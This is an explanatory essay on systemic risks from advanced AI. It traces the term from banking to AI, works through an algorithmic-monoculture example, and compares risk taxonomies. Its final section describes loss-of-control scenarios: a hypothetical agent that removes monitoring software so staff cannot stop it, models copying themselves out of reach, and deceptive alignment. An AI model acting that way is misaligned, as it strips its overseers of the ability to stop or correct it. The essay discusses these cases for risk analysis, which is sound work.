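# Systemic risks from advanced AI: what the category covers and whether it is one family

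## What makes a risk systemic

"Systemic risk" is a term from banking that researchers and lawmakers now apply to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They use it for dangers as different as losing control of an AI model, a large cyberattack, election manipulation, discrimination against millions of people and irreversible social change. Economists originally meant something far narrower, and much of the confusion about the AI version comes from how the meaning widened.

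In the European Union's AI Act and most technical writing, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can therefore carry the same risk. A source of risk is a factor that helps cause a harm. If someone steals patient records through a security flaw in a model, the flaw is the source of risk and the theft is the harm. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products, so the same model may answer customers' questions, sort job applications and write software. Its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, not a hospital or other customer that uses it.

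### From bank runs to complex systems

The fear that one failing bank will pull down others gained prominence after the Great Depression, and economists turned it into a formal concept in the 1980s and 1990s. It entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report, officially the *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Alexandre Lamfalussy's committee was studying netting, in which banks that owe each other many payments cancel these against each other and settle only the difference. The committee defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution runs short of cash or fails, cannot pay what it owes on time, and thereby causes others to run short or fail. Large exposures that stay open for long add to this risk, as do payment systems that pass exposures from one bank to the next too suddenly for anyone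 to manage them.

In *What Is Systemic Risk* (2003), George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott shifted the emphasis from the chain to the system. They define systemic risk as the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The evidence for such a breakdown is that most or all of the parts move together, as when banks fail in a cluster. The definition leaves open why the parts move together, and Kaufman and Scott found three different explanations in the literature.

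One idea of systemic risk is the macroshock, which is large enough to hit most of the economy at nearly the same time. Another is the chain reaction. Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B. If the loss is larger than B's capital (the cushion that absorbs losses before creditors suffer), B defaults on its debt to Bank C, and so on until a bank has enough capital to take the loss. Eddie George, then governor of the Bank of England, compared banks linked in this way to roped mountaineers. The last idea is the common shock, which Kaufman and Scott call "correlation without direct causation". One bank fails, and depositors and investors pull their money out of others with similar loans or investments. This can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing.

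An old dispute about banking, which also bears on AI, is whether banks fail together because one failure causes others or because they made the same bad bets. Kaufman and Scott argue that the second explanation is usually right and that one bank's failure rarely causes others. They cite a simulation of lending between American banks in early 1998. Even if creditors lost 40% of what they had lent, the failure of the largest borrower would have sunk only two to six other banks, which held under 1% of all bank assets. Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American bank when it failed in 1984, held deposits or loans from nearly 2,300 other banks. Congressional staff calculated that a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made 27 of those banks insolvent.

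Others read the record differently. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, writing during the mortgage crisis, cites an estimate that contagion and chains of illiquidity caused between a third and a half of bank failures in the Depression, but he also notes research that blames the banks' own weaknesses. Kaufman and Scott wrote five years before the 2008 crisis, so they could not test their view against it. Their evidence is still a reason not to assume that one failure caused the next just because several happened together.

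Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, complained that existing definitions disagreed about the trigger and the consequences, and shared only the idea that some event sets off a chain of bad economic results. One popular definition refers to cumulative losses from an event that starts a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues credit it to Schwarcz, but he was quoting Kaufman (1996), in *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation*. Schwarcz's own definition requires a shock to bring down a chain of markets or institutions, or to cause a chain of significant losses to financial institutions. It adds the condition that capital must become more expensive or scarcer as a result. He also warned against using the term after the fact as a political label for any large financial failure.

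After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up a board to oversee the financial system as a whole. The regulation defines a systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could do serious damage to the real economy and to the functioning of the EU's internal market. A 2019 amendment clarified that this can mean the economy of a single member state. The definition covers any disruption that starts in the financial system and could do such damage outside it, whether or not failures spread from one institution to another.

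Scientists who study complex systems, meaning systems with many interacting parts, then applied the term outside finance. Helbing (2010), in a paper for the International Risk Governance Council, used it for risks that can set off unexpected large-scale changes in a system or pose uncontrollable large-scale threats to it. He noted that research on such risks had often dealt with earthquakes, tsunamis, blackouts and nuclear accidents. Three years later, in a definition that Hacker and colleagues reprint, he narrowed the term to the risk of interdependent, "cascading" failures in a network of connected components.

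The sociologist Ortwin Renn and his co-authors combined the two. Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018), in *Systemic Risks*, describe risks that cross national borders and do not stay within one place or system. They spread by contagion, often through a network, so a local event that looks harmless can cause a whole system to collapse. A later definition by Renn and others, also in Hacker and colleagues' collection, adds that the effects reach systems other than the one where the trouble began. A risk that starts in software and ends in politics or public health easily fits this definition.

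### The cascade sense and the large-scale sense

The term "systemic risk" has two meanings. In the cascade sense, it is the risk that failures spread through connected parts until a system breaks down. In the large-scale sense, it is the risk of harm to a whole society or economy, however the harm comes about. The two are easy to treat as one because the standard example, the 2008 financial crisis, fits both.

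A cascade can destroy a whole system without doing much damage outside it. Suppose an island has four small banks that lend to one another. One defaults, its losses exceed the capital of the next, and within a week all four have closed. The cascade has destroyed the island's banking system, but the national economy is barely affected. Under the EU's financial definition, this might not count as systemic, because it does no serious damage to the economy of any member state.

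An earthquake that flattens a capital city does enormous harm to a whole society. The buildings fall because the ground shakes under all of them, not because their neighbors fell. The damage may then cascade if broken gas lines start fires or the loss of the ministries paralyzes the provinces, but the first and perhaps larger part of the harm comes directly from the earthquake.

Both senses appear in writing about AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use the cascade sense. In one of their examples, a power outage takes down internet connections, which causes more power outages that then spread to telecommunications. They expect similar dynamics as companies connect AI systems to infrastructure, and they argue that the more closely an AI system is connected to others, the more easily problems can spread between them. They also criticize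 the AI Act's definition, which they say largely ignores cascades. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, start from the large-scale sense, in which a risk is systemic if a misbehaving system can affect a large part of society by harming its values, assets or goods. Their examples include a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid that suddenly blacks out a country, and the slow growth of political polarization through the interaction of social media, ranking algorithms and public opinion.

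The two senses call for different remedies. More capital in each bank, fewer connections, or a switch that isolates the failing part can help stop a cascade. These measures do nothing for buildings that all stand on the same fault line, which need a remedy that acts on the shared cause or makes each building stronger. Anyone who proposes one policy for "systemic risks from AI" therefore needs to know which sense is meant, and a list of such risks may well contain both.

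### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to apply the older concept to AI. They collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew from them four criteria for judging a risk.

The first criterion is scale and scope. A systemic risk affects large portions of a system, whereas an individual risk affects one person or a few. The next criterion is collective harm, which is harm to a group or institution that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals. If a thousand unrelated trials end in wrong verdicts and people stop trusting the courts as a result, the loss of trust is a further harm beyond the injustice in each case. Scale alone would be too weak a test. Car accidents injure huge numbers of people, but a 2003 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), quoted at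 length in an early draft by Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), excludes them as events with only an isolated impact on society. The report focuses on risks to the systems on which society depends, such as health care, transport and telecommunications.

The other two criteria are possible irreversibility, meaning that no one may be able to repair the damage, and complexity. Hacker and colleagues use complexity to cover the interactions and connections that let effects cascade and make the outcome partly unpredictable, even to someone who understands each component. Complexity therefore covers the cascade sense of systemic risk, while scale and collective harm cover most of the large-scale sense.

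Irreversibility is a less established criterion for systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues write that definitions of systemic risk emphasize it, but none of the seven definitions they reprint includes the word or the idea, and only one, about climate change, mentions how long the effects last. Finance offers little support either. Kaufman and Scott found that the share prices of sound banks usually recovered within a day or two of another bank's failure, and even economies that suffer a severe banking crisis normally grow again. There may be excellent reasons to care more about irreversible harms, but those reasons concern how bad a harm is and have little to do with whether it is a harm to a system.

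It is also unclear how much the criteria exclude. Hacker and colleagues set no thresholds and do not state whether a risk must meet all four. They apply the framework to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and environmental damage, and all three qualify as systemic. Isolated incidents, such as a wrong birthday in a chatbot's answer, do not. In their view, even ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered children may not count, as long as such cases remain exceptional. Distinguishing incidents from patterns is sensible, but almost any serious fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users will look like a pattern, so the criteria may work better as questions to ask about a risk than as a test for excluding some risks.

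Alongside the criteria, Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a systemic risk can arise:

- **One model.** Many organizations adopt the same model, and its faults appear everywhere at once. If a leading language model is biased, the bias turns up in hiring, lending and the moderation of online content.
- **Several models.** Different models fail in a synchronized or connected way. Financial firms whose models learned from similar data may all sell at the same moment and deepen a market fall.
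- **Model and platform.** A company builds a model into a large online platform, which spreads or amplifies what the model produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced sexualized images of people without their consent on a large scale.
- **Model and institution.** Public bodies or financial firms make a model part of high-stakes decisions. Predictive policing software that learned from biased records can send more patrols to the same neighborhoods and so entrench the old pattern.

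The first pair concerns how failures come to coincide, and it has close parallels in finance. The OECD names two mechanisms behind systemic risk in financial markets: agents who behave in synchrony, as when everyone sells at once, and agents who are connected by what they owe each other. Trading models that sell together are an example of the first. A single dominant model resembles a firm on which a whole market depends. In 1998 the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default, and the Federal Reserve arranged a settlement of its debts because it feared what a sudden default would do to markets. Schwarcz argues that the danger came from the size of the fund's exposure to others and had nothing to do with its being a hedge fund. By the same reasoning, the systemic risk from a model depends on how many organizations rely on it and for what, so a modest model that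 many organizations use for critical work could matter more than a highly capable one that few people use.

The platform and institution levels describe where a model operates, and they can overlap with the other levels. Grok on X, for example, is both a single model and a model on a platform. A police force is one institution, but it may buy the same software as fifty other forces. The levels are best used as places to look for problems, since one case can fall under several.

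### Ten hospitals and one model

The single-model level is the least like a bank run and probably the most specific to AI. For example, suppose that ten hospitals each rely on an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and that each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year.

If the ten systems are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely, the expected number of failures per year is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

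If all ten hospitals instead depend on one model, which also has a 1% chance of failing, all ten fail when it fails and otherwise none does. The expected number of failures is still 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail is now 1%.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 9.6% | 1% |
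| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

The two arrangements differ only in how the failures are bunched, which can't be seen from the average or from a few good years. An inspector who visited the hospitals one at a time would find no difference, because each hospital faces the same 1% risk in both. An inspector who counted the years with any failure would prefer the shared model, because it gives ninety-nine years in a hundred without a failure.

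Bunching matters because ten hospitals failing at once is almost certainly more than ten times as bad as one failing. If one emergency department goes down, ambulances can drive to another, but not if all ten are down. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals out of action, so that one failure causes 1 unit of harm and ten together cause 100. The average yearly harm is then about 0.11 units with independent systems and 1 unit with the shared model, roughly nine times as much, though the average number of failures is the same. The exact rule is invented, but the shared model would do more harm on average under any rule that makes joint failures disproportionately bad. Losing emergency care across the whole region is worse than ten hospitals each losing theirs on different days, and is the simplest form of the collective harm in the criteria above.

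Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organizations use the same model, or closely related ones, for the same kind of decision. The term borrows from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one blight. Monoculture can also concentrate harm on particular people. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects one good candidate in five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that judges the candidate the same way each time, the chance is one in five, even though each employer's error rate is the same as before.

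Monoculture can produce large-scale harm without contagion between the parts. The hospitals need not exchange data or money. They are closest to Kaufman and Scott's banks with the same bad loans, or to buildings on one fault line. A cascade could follow, for instance if patients from the ten hospitals overwhelmed an eleventh, but the simultaneous failure comes first. Calling the path from model to hospital a cascade too would blur a useful difference, because cutting every link between the hospitals would not prevent their simultaneous failure.

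Monoculture spreads because it has real advantages. Kolt and colleagues point out that general-purpose models are expensive to train and cheap to reuse, so sharing them is efficient. A hospital that replaced a well-tested common model with a homemade one might raise its own chance of failure from 1% to 5%. The Lamfalussy committee faced much the same trade-off with netting. Netting could cut the value of payments between banks by 80% or more in certain cases and reduce what each bank stood to lose, but it could also move risk onto the central party through which all payments ran. The committee asked for safeguards rather than rejecting netting. Among other things, it wanted such a system to be able to complete the day's payments even if the participant with the largest debt could not pay. Hospitals could adopt a comparable rule by keeping staff and paper procedures ready for when the model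 is down.

Insurance and diversification, the usual answers to risk, are much less effective against systemic risks. An investor who spreads money over many unrelated ventures can expect gains on some to offset losses on others, but as Schwarcz notes, nobody can diversify away a risk that moves with the whole market. Similarly, an insurer of ten independent hospitals is reasonably safe holding enough money for one or two claims, but if the hospitals all rely on the same model, it needs enough for ten at once.

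Buying from different companies does not make the failures independent either. Ten vendors may have built on the same underlying model or trained on much the same data, and Kolt and colleagues report that an attack that works against one model can also work against others with a similar architecture. Suppose that each hospital has its own system, but that a component common to all ten accounts for a tenth of each hospital's 1% risk. The chance that all ten fail together is then about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the figure for the fully shared model but still about 10¹⁷ times the figure for independent systems. To know its share in the joint risk, a hospital would have to find out what the other nine hospitals' suppliers have built on, which it could not learn from its own tests.

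## Thirteen categories of systemic risk from AI

The four criteria help to judge a risk once someone has named it, but they do not list the risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) attempts such a list, based on a review of academic literature. It sorts the dangers found there into thirteen categories and separately lists fifty sources of risk. Its first author, Risto Uuk, heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

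### From 1,781 documents to thirteen categories

The team chose its search terms after a brief, unstructured look at the literature, relying partly on its own sense of which words researchers use. Searches of three academic databases returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers each screened every title and abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then thoroughly checked the 112 documents that were left and dropped 26: 16 did not discuss or describe risks, four did not discuss large-scale risks, three were not mainly about AI, one was not academic, and two could not be found in full text. The team built the taxonomy from the other 86.

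The researchers then recorded each risk and each source of risk in the 86 papers. They call the result a rapid review and an initial classification, and they announced slower follow-up work that might change the categories. No refined version seems to have appeared. *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, an undated notice for a talk by Uuk, presents the same 86 papers, 13 categories and 50 sources as "early findings".

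Uuk and colleagues followed the EU's AI Act in using "systemic risk" in the large-scale sense. This choice mattered because few of the papers are presented as being about systemic risk. Only four of the 86 titles contain the term, and two of those papers are about finance. Nineteen titles mention catastrophic risk or existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects. One paper is about the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A title is a poor guide to a paper's contents, but in many cases it was probably Uuk and colleagues, rather than the original authors, who called these risks systemic.

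As Uuk and colleagues acknowledge, the screening was also subjective and may have excluded useful papers. They excluded *When Brain Computer Interfaces Pose an Existential Risk* on the ground that it did not discuss large-scale risks, which is surprising given its title.

They also acknowledge that a significant portion of the 86 papers had not been peer-reviewed, but they included them to capture more views in a young field. More importantly, they take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible or how much it matters. Each category is on the list because a paper found in the search discussed it. The list is therefore good evidence of what academics worry about, but it isn't evidence that any of these risks is likely.

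### The categories and their sources

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Control | AI acts against human interests, because its goals differ from people's or because people lose control of it |
| Democracy | Democratic processes and public trust in institutions erode |
| Discrimination | AI creates or deepens inequality and bias on a large scale |
| Economy | Upheaval in the labor market, greater inequality of wealth, unstable finance, exploitation of workers |
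| Environment | AI adds to climate change and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violation of human rights and freedoms |
| Governance | AI is so complex and changes so fast that regulation and oversight fail |
| Harms to non-humans | Large-scale harm to animals, and the creation of AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things |
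| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships that is very hard or impossible to undo |
| Power | Military, economic or political power gathers in the hands of those who control AI |
| Security | Threats to national and international security, including cyber warfare, arms races and instability between states |
| Warfare | AI makes nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons more effective, or makes them fail dangerously |

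The fifty sources of risk are of several kinds. Some are properties of a model, such as the ability to persuade people or make a pathogen more lethal, or deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share human goals during development but behaves dangerously once people use it. Others are human habits, such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a model's output without checking it. The market sources include races between developers, dependence on a few providers, and algorithmic monoculture, which is the problem in the example of the ten hospitals. The list also includes connections that let a fault in one network spread to others. The taxonomy therefore includes the cascade sense of systemic risk as a cause of harm, but uses the large-scale sense to define what counts as a risk.

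Uuk and colleagues stress sources of risk that keep people from noticing a harm. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, whom they quote at length, explains that people may not know an AI system made a decision, or may be unable to show that it caused a loss. Even a person who knows may find the loss too small to be worth contesting, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. If a pricing model overcharges ten million customers by $3 each, the total is $30 million, but no single customer has much reason to sue. The harm can then grow for years, and may never come before courts that mainly hear individual complaints.

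The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues does not link its list of risk sources to its list of risk categories. Energy-intensive training presumably contributes to the environment category and little else, whereas races between developers could contribute to most of the thirteen. A chart of these links would do much to show whether the categories belong together.

### Operational, societal, existential

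In their conclusion, Uuk and colleagues write that the risks range from operational concerns like control and security, to effects on democracy and fundamental rights, to existential considerations such as irreversible change. This summary uses five of the thirteen categories as examples. The researchers did not sort the categories into these three groups when they reviewed the papers, and they do not say where they would put the other eight categories: discrimination, economy, environment, governance, harms to non-humans, information, power and warfare.

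Four of the eight, discrimination, economy, information and power, fit easily among the effects on society, which would then account for six of the thirteen categories. Environment could join them because a hotter climate harms people, though the damage extends beyond people. Harms to non-humans could not, because the victims are animals and possibly machines. Governance might count as operational if that term covers regulators' work as well as running an AI model. Warfare is the hardest to place, because a fault in the software that controls nuclear weapons is an operational failure, the destruction of a city is a societal harm, and a full nuclear exchange might be an existential one.

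Even the five examples fit their groups only loosely. Control is classed as an operational concern, but many of the passages Uuk and colleagues collected under it describe AI disempowering humanity or causing its extinction. The definition of irreversible change, which is classed as existential, covers lasting damage to norms and relationships, and a society could survive that.

The three labels classify risks by different criteria. "Operational" refers to where the problem starts, "societal" to who is harmed, and "existential" to how severe and permanent the harm is. A single event can fit all three, so further coding would not sort the thirteen categories neatly under them.

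### Harms, sources and overlaps

A list of harms should not contain sources of risk, and governance looks like a source. A weak regulator leads to harm only when an unsafe model gets past it. Uuk and colleagues' fifty sources of risk also include "rapid development outpacing regulation", which is nearly the same as their governance category. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) faced this difficulty in *The AI Risk Repository*, which collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications and frameworks. They excluded an entry called "Governance - Regulation" because its original author had not explained how regulation was a risk, but they kept a subcategory for governance failure.

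Concentrated power is harder to classify. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) treats both concentrated power and limited governance as conditions that allow harm. That makes sense if a company that runs the AI in a country's banks and ministries uses its position to block safety rules. But even if the company behaved impeccably, citizens could still object that they depend on its goodwill and cannot dismiss it. Anyone who accepts this objection will count concentrated power as a harm in itself as well as a source of other harms. Limited governance can hardly be a harm in itself, because a weak regulator matters only when there is something dangerous to regulate.

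The security and warfare categories overlap, and the boundary between them is odd. Uuk and colleagues put cyber warfare under security and define warfare in terms of nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen would fall under warfare even in peacetime. An arms race in nuclear command software fits both definitions, but a swarm of armed drones with ordinary explosives doesn't fit either very well, although many people would think of it first as an example of AI in war.

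Uuk and colleagues add that systemic risks are usually cumulative and often resemble climate change more than sudden events. This description fits growing inequality or a slow loss of trust, but it fits poorly for a nuclear launch or a model that escapes its operators' control within hours.

The categories overlap enough that one disinformation campaign could involve seven of the thirteen. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a small case in which a fake video, circulated before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform took it down after reports. Suppose instead that a foreign government used AI agents to make thousands of such videos falsely telling minority voters that their polling stations had closed. This campaign would count under information, democracy, security,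 fundamental rights and discrimination. If the winner then rewrote the electoral rules to stay in office permanently, power and irreversible change would also apply.

Adding up the categories would therefore be misleading. A tally of incidents by category would count the campaign five or seven times, and the number of categories is a poor guide to the number of separate dangers.

A map of a literature need not have exclusive categories, just as a library can file a book under several subject headings to help readers find it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long catalog for engineers and writers of safety standards, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They write that its overlapping categories are meant to help readers search and are "not intended to serve as a taxonomy". Overlap is right for a checklist because reading about a risk twice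 takes an engineer only a few extra minutes, while missing it could lead them to release an unsafe product.

The reply is adequate for Uuk and colleagues' list when people use it to find papers or check for gaps. It is less adequate when a government divides the categories among its agencies, since two agencies may each assume that the other is handling disinformation. It also gives no reason to think the thirteen categories belong together, because risks can be listed under one heading without having a common cause or needing the same response.

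### Environment, governance failure and harms to non-humans

**Environment.** Schön and colleagues, writing for the German Informatics Society, separate AI's direct footprint, such as the electricity and water that data centers use, from the systemic risks that arise as AI changes other industries. One such risk is a rebound effect, where greater efficiency leads to greater use. If AI route planning cuts the fuel per delivery by 20%, and cheaper delivery leads people to order 50% more, total fuel use rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). The direct footprint is easier to measure. Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite efficiency gains and more purchases of renewable energy, though this figure covers the whole company and not just its AI. Schön and colleagues examine the systemic risks with a framework and case studies, drawn from a literature review and six interviews,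 and call the size of these risks uncertain. There is therefore a strong case that AI adds to emissions, but it is still unclear whether its indirect effects are larger than its direct ones.

**Governance failure.** The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from the most advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of limits on what a deployed system may do. An assessment based on public documents can miss what a government does quietly and can credit rules that nobody enforces. It also measures lack of preparation, and a country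 could score badly for years without suffering harm, which is one more reason to regard governance failure as a source of risk.

**Harms to non-humans.** This category covers two different concerns. AI may harm animals on a large scale, for instance if software made crowded barns cheaper to run, and developers may create AI that can suffer. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) speculate that a future civilization could run vast numbers of sentient digital workers in terrible conditions, or accidentally create suffering minds inside a detailed simulation of evolution. Both scenarios depend on whether a computer program can feel anything. Slattery and colleagues found AI welfare in only 3% of the frameworks they reviewed, and they argue that it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems. Evidence about AI and animals is scarcer than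 argument about digital minds. The category also fits poorly with the definition that Uuk and colleagues started from, because the suffering of an animal or a program does not obviously threaten a society or an economy.

### Where other schemes put loss of control

Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model, is useful for comparing rival schemes because almost all of them include it somewhere. Uuk and colleagues make it a separate category of systemic risk, unlike most others who use the word "systemic".

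*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks by how the harm comes about into three classes: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on more than a hundred experts. Cyberattacks are misuse and loss of control is a malfunction. The systemic class contains only effects on the labor market and risks to human autonomy, such as the decline of skills that people hand over to AI. Bengio and colleagues call a risk systemic if it results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and they note that the EU uses the term differently. A single model that escaped from a laboratory and did enormous damage would therefore be a systemic risk under the EU's definition but not under theirs.

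The systemic class is short partly because the 2026 edition has a narrower scope. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition leaves out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. The omission of environmental effects therefore does not imply that they matter less. The 2026 edition also states that its classes are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

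*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) used a very similar division three years earlier, with three risks in each class. It put accidents under unreliability, alongside discrimination and a combined risk of misinformation and privacy violations. Accidents include models that pursue goals at odds with human ones, up to catastrophic and existential outcomes. Misuse covers cybercrime, biological threats and political abuse. The systemic class contains the concentration of economic power, the spread of one company's values through its models, and disruption when society cannot adapt fast enough. Under this scheme, the imaginary election campaign is misuse because someone intended it, but a chatbot that gave voters the wrong polling date by mistake would fall under unreliability, even though people would miss their chance to vote in both cases.

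Grey and Segerie replace the malfunctions category with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not want, and they place loss of control under it. Their systemic category includes mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the permanent entrenchment of today's values. They treat competitive races and coordination failures separately, as amplifiers that make every other risk more likely and more severe. Much of what Uuk and colleagues put under governance fits more neatly among these amplifiers.

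Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) similarly argues that discussions of accidents and misuse usually cover only the last step before the harm, meaning the engineer who made a mistake or the criminal who used the tool. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structural risk" for earlier causes, including how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions and the pressures on those who build it. For example, better sensors and analysis might let one country find another's missile submarines. Even if the software worked perfectly and nobody abused it, the threatened country would have more reason to launch first in a crisis. Loss of control would be an accident at its last step, but a race that led the developer to skip its tests would be a structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant the structural view to supplement the other two.

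Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. This splits loss of control into several types. If a research prototype escapes from a laboratory that expected it to have little effect, the harm is "bigger than expected". If a company releases a major product in good faith and cannot control it, the result is "worse than expected". If the company knew of the danger and went ahead for profit, it showed "willful indifference". If control is lost through the interaction of many companies' systems, with no one clearly to blame, the type is diffusion of responsibility. The technical failure could be much the same in all these cases, so the scheme is more useful to a court deciding who is responsible than to an engineer.

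Slattery and colleagues use two taxonomies because they decided that one was not enough. The first assigns each risk exactly one value for who caused it, whether it was caused on purpose, and when. The second sorts harms and hazards into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and a risk can fall under several. Neither taxonomy has a separate class for systemic risks. Loss of control appears mainly in the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, which is part of the domain of AI safety and failures. The frameworks they reviewed covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to twenty, so a risk's absence from any one list means very little.

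The World Internet Conference groups risks by impact. It places loss of control under catastrophic and existential risks, separate from failures in critical systems and from long-term effects on work and education. It, too, warns that one incident often involves several areas.

| Scheme | Sorts risks by | Place of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Mostly the kind of harm | A systemic risk with its own category |
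| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm comes about | Malfunctions |
| Maham and Küspert | How the harm comes about | Unreliability, as an accident |
| Grey and Segerie | Cause | Misalignment |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Step in the causal chain | An accident, possibly with structural causes |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability | Several types, depending on who is answerable |
| Slattery and colleagues | Kind of hazard or harm (domain taxonomy) | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
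| World Internet Conference | Impact | Catastrophic and existential risks |

Darius and colleagues' classification differs most from the others. It covers what can go wrong when several AI systems interact, with categories such as communication between systems, harmful coalitions among them, and dependence on events early in a system's life. These categories describe behavior that emerges from a group of systems, and hardly any of Uuk and colleagues' thirteen has a counterpart among them. Both teams call their subject systemic risk, but a reader who knew only one list could easily fail to recognize that the other was about the same subject.

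Agreement among the schemes is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors overlap. Uuk helped write the AI Risk Repository, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote papers with both Uuk and Hacker, belonged to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. The overlap also makes the disagreement about loss of control more significant. All three schemes that treat "systemic" as one class among several put loss of control outside that class. Uuk and colleagues include it because they classify risks by how large the harm could be, whereas the other schemes go by how it comes about. The choice between these approaches also matters in practice, since Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for AI providers over whether "systemic risk" should concentrate on the most extreme dangers.

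The boundary is also less firm than it looks in the table. Grey and Segerie's systemic class includes enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and Bengio and colleagues' class includes the loss of autonomy. A society that handed over one decision after another until it could no longer take them back would have lost control of its AI without any model having malfunctioned. These schemes class that gradual loss of control as systemic, but not a sudden one.

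## Loss of control and threats to security

People have lost control of a model when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down, even if doing so is still possible. Reliability matters because a working off switch is little use to people who don't know they need it. An operator who stops a model only because someone happened to notice an odd log entry does not have reliable control of it.

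### Control, malfunction and misuse

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to cut the company's bill for rented computers. The agent does so, partly by removing the monitoring software through which staff could have stopped it. The staff have lost control of the agent, even though it did its task well and nobody directed the harm. If the agent had instead misread the invoices and increased the bill, that would be a malfunction, because it would have failed at its task. If an employee had told it to wipe a competitor's machines and it had obeyed, that would be misuse, because a person would have directed the harm.

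Bengio and colleagues use "malfunction" more broadly, to include loss of control. The narrow meaning is worth keeping because ordinary malfunctions tend to become rarer as models improve, while the skills that could let a model escape supervision improve with its other skills.

Sudden loss of control requires both a capability and a tendency. The model must be able to get past the restraints on it, for instance by finding security flaws or hiding what it does, and it must be inclined to do so without being asked.

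An AI system need not be hostile to seek extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that these help with many different tasks, so a system may seek them merely as a means. They add that a capable system will not necessarily do so, since this depends on the system and the constraints around it.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the same parts. The company argues that its Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone knowing. A misaligned model is one inclined to act against its developers' intentions. The third part is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of the other claims were wrong. Anthropic is least confident about the most important case, a model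 with pervasive hidden misalignment, for which it considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to be enough.

Whether a failure stays contained depends on whether people notice it, can still cut the model off, and can repair the damage. People could not cut off a model that had copied itself to computers its developer cannot find. Nor could they cut off a model that runs a power grid nobody remembers how to operate by hand, even if the model has done no damage yet. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "existential" for permanent harm, so on their account even a disaster on the scale of civilization is not existential as long as people survive and can restore both a viable society and their own say in its future.

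### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

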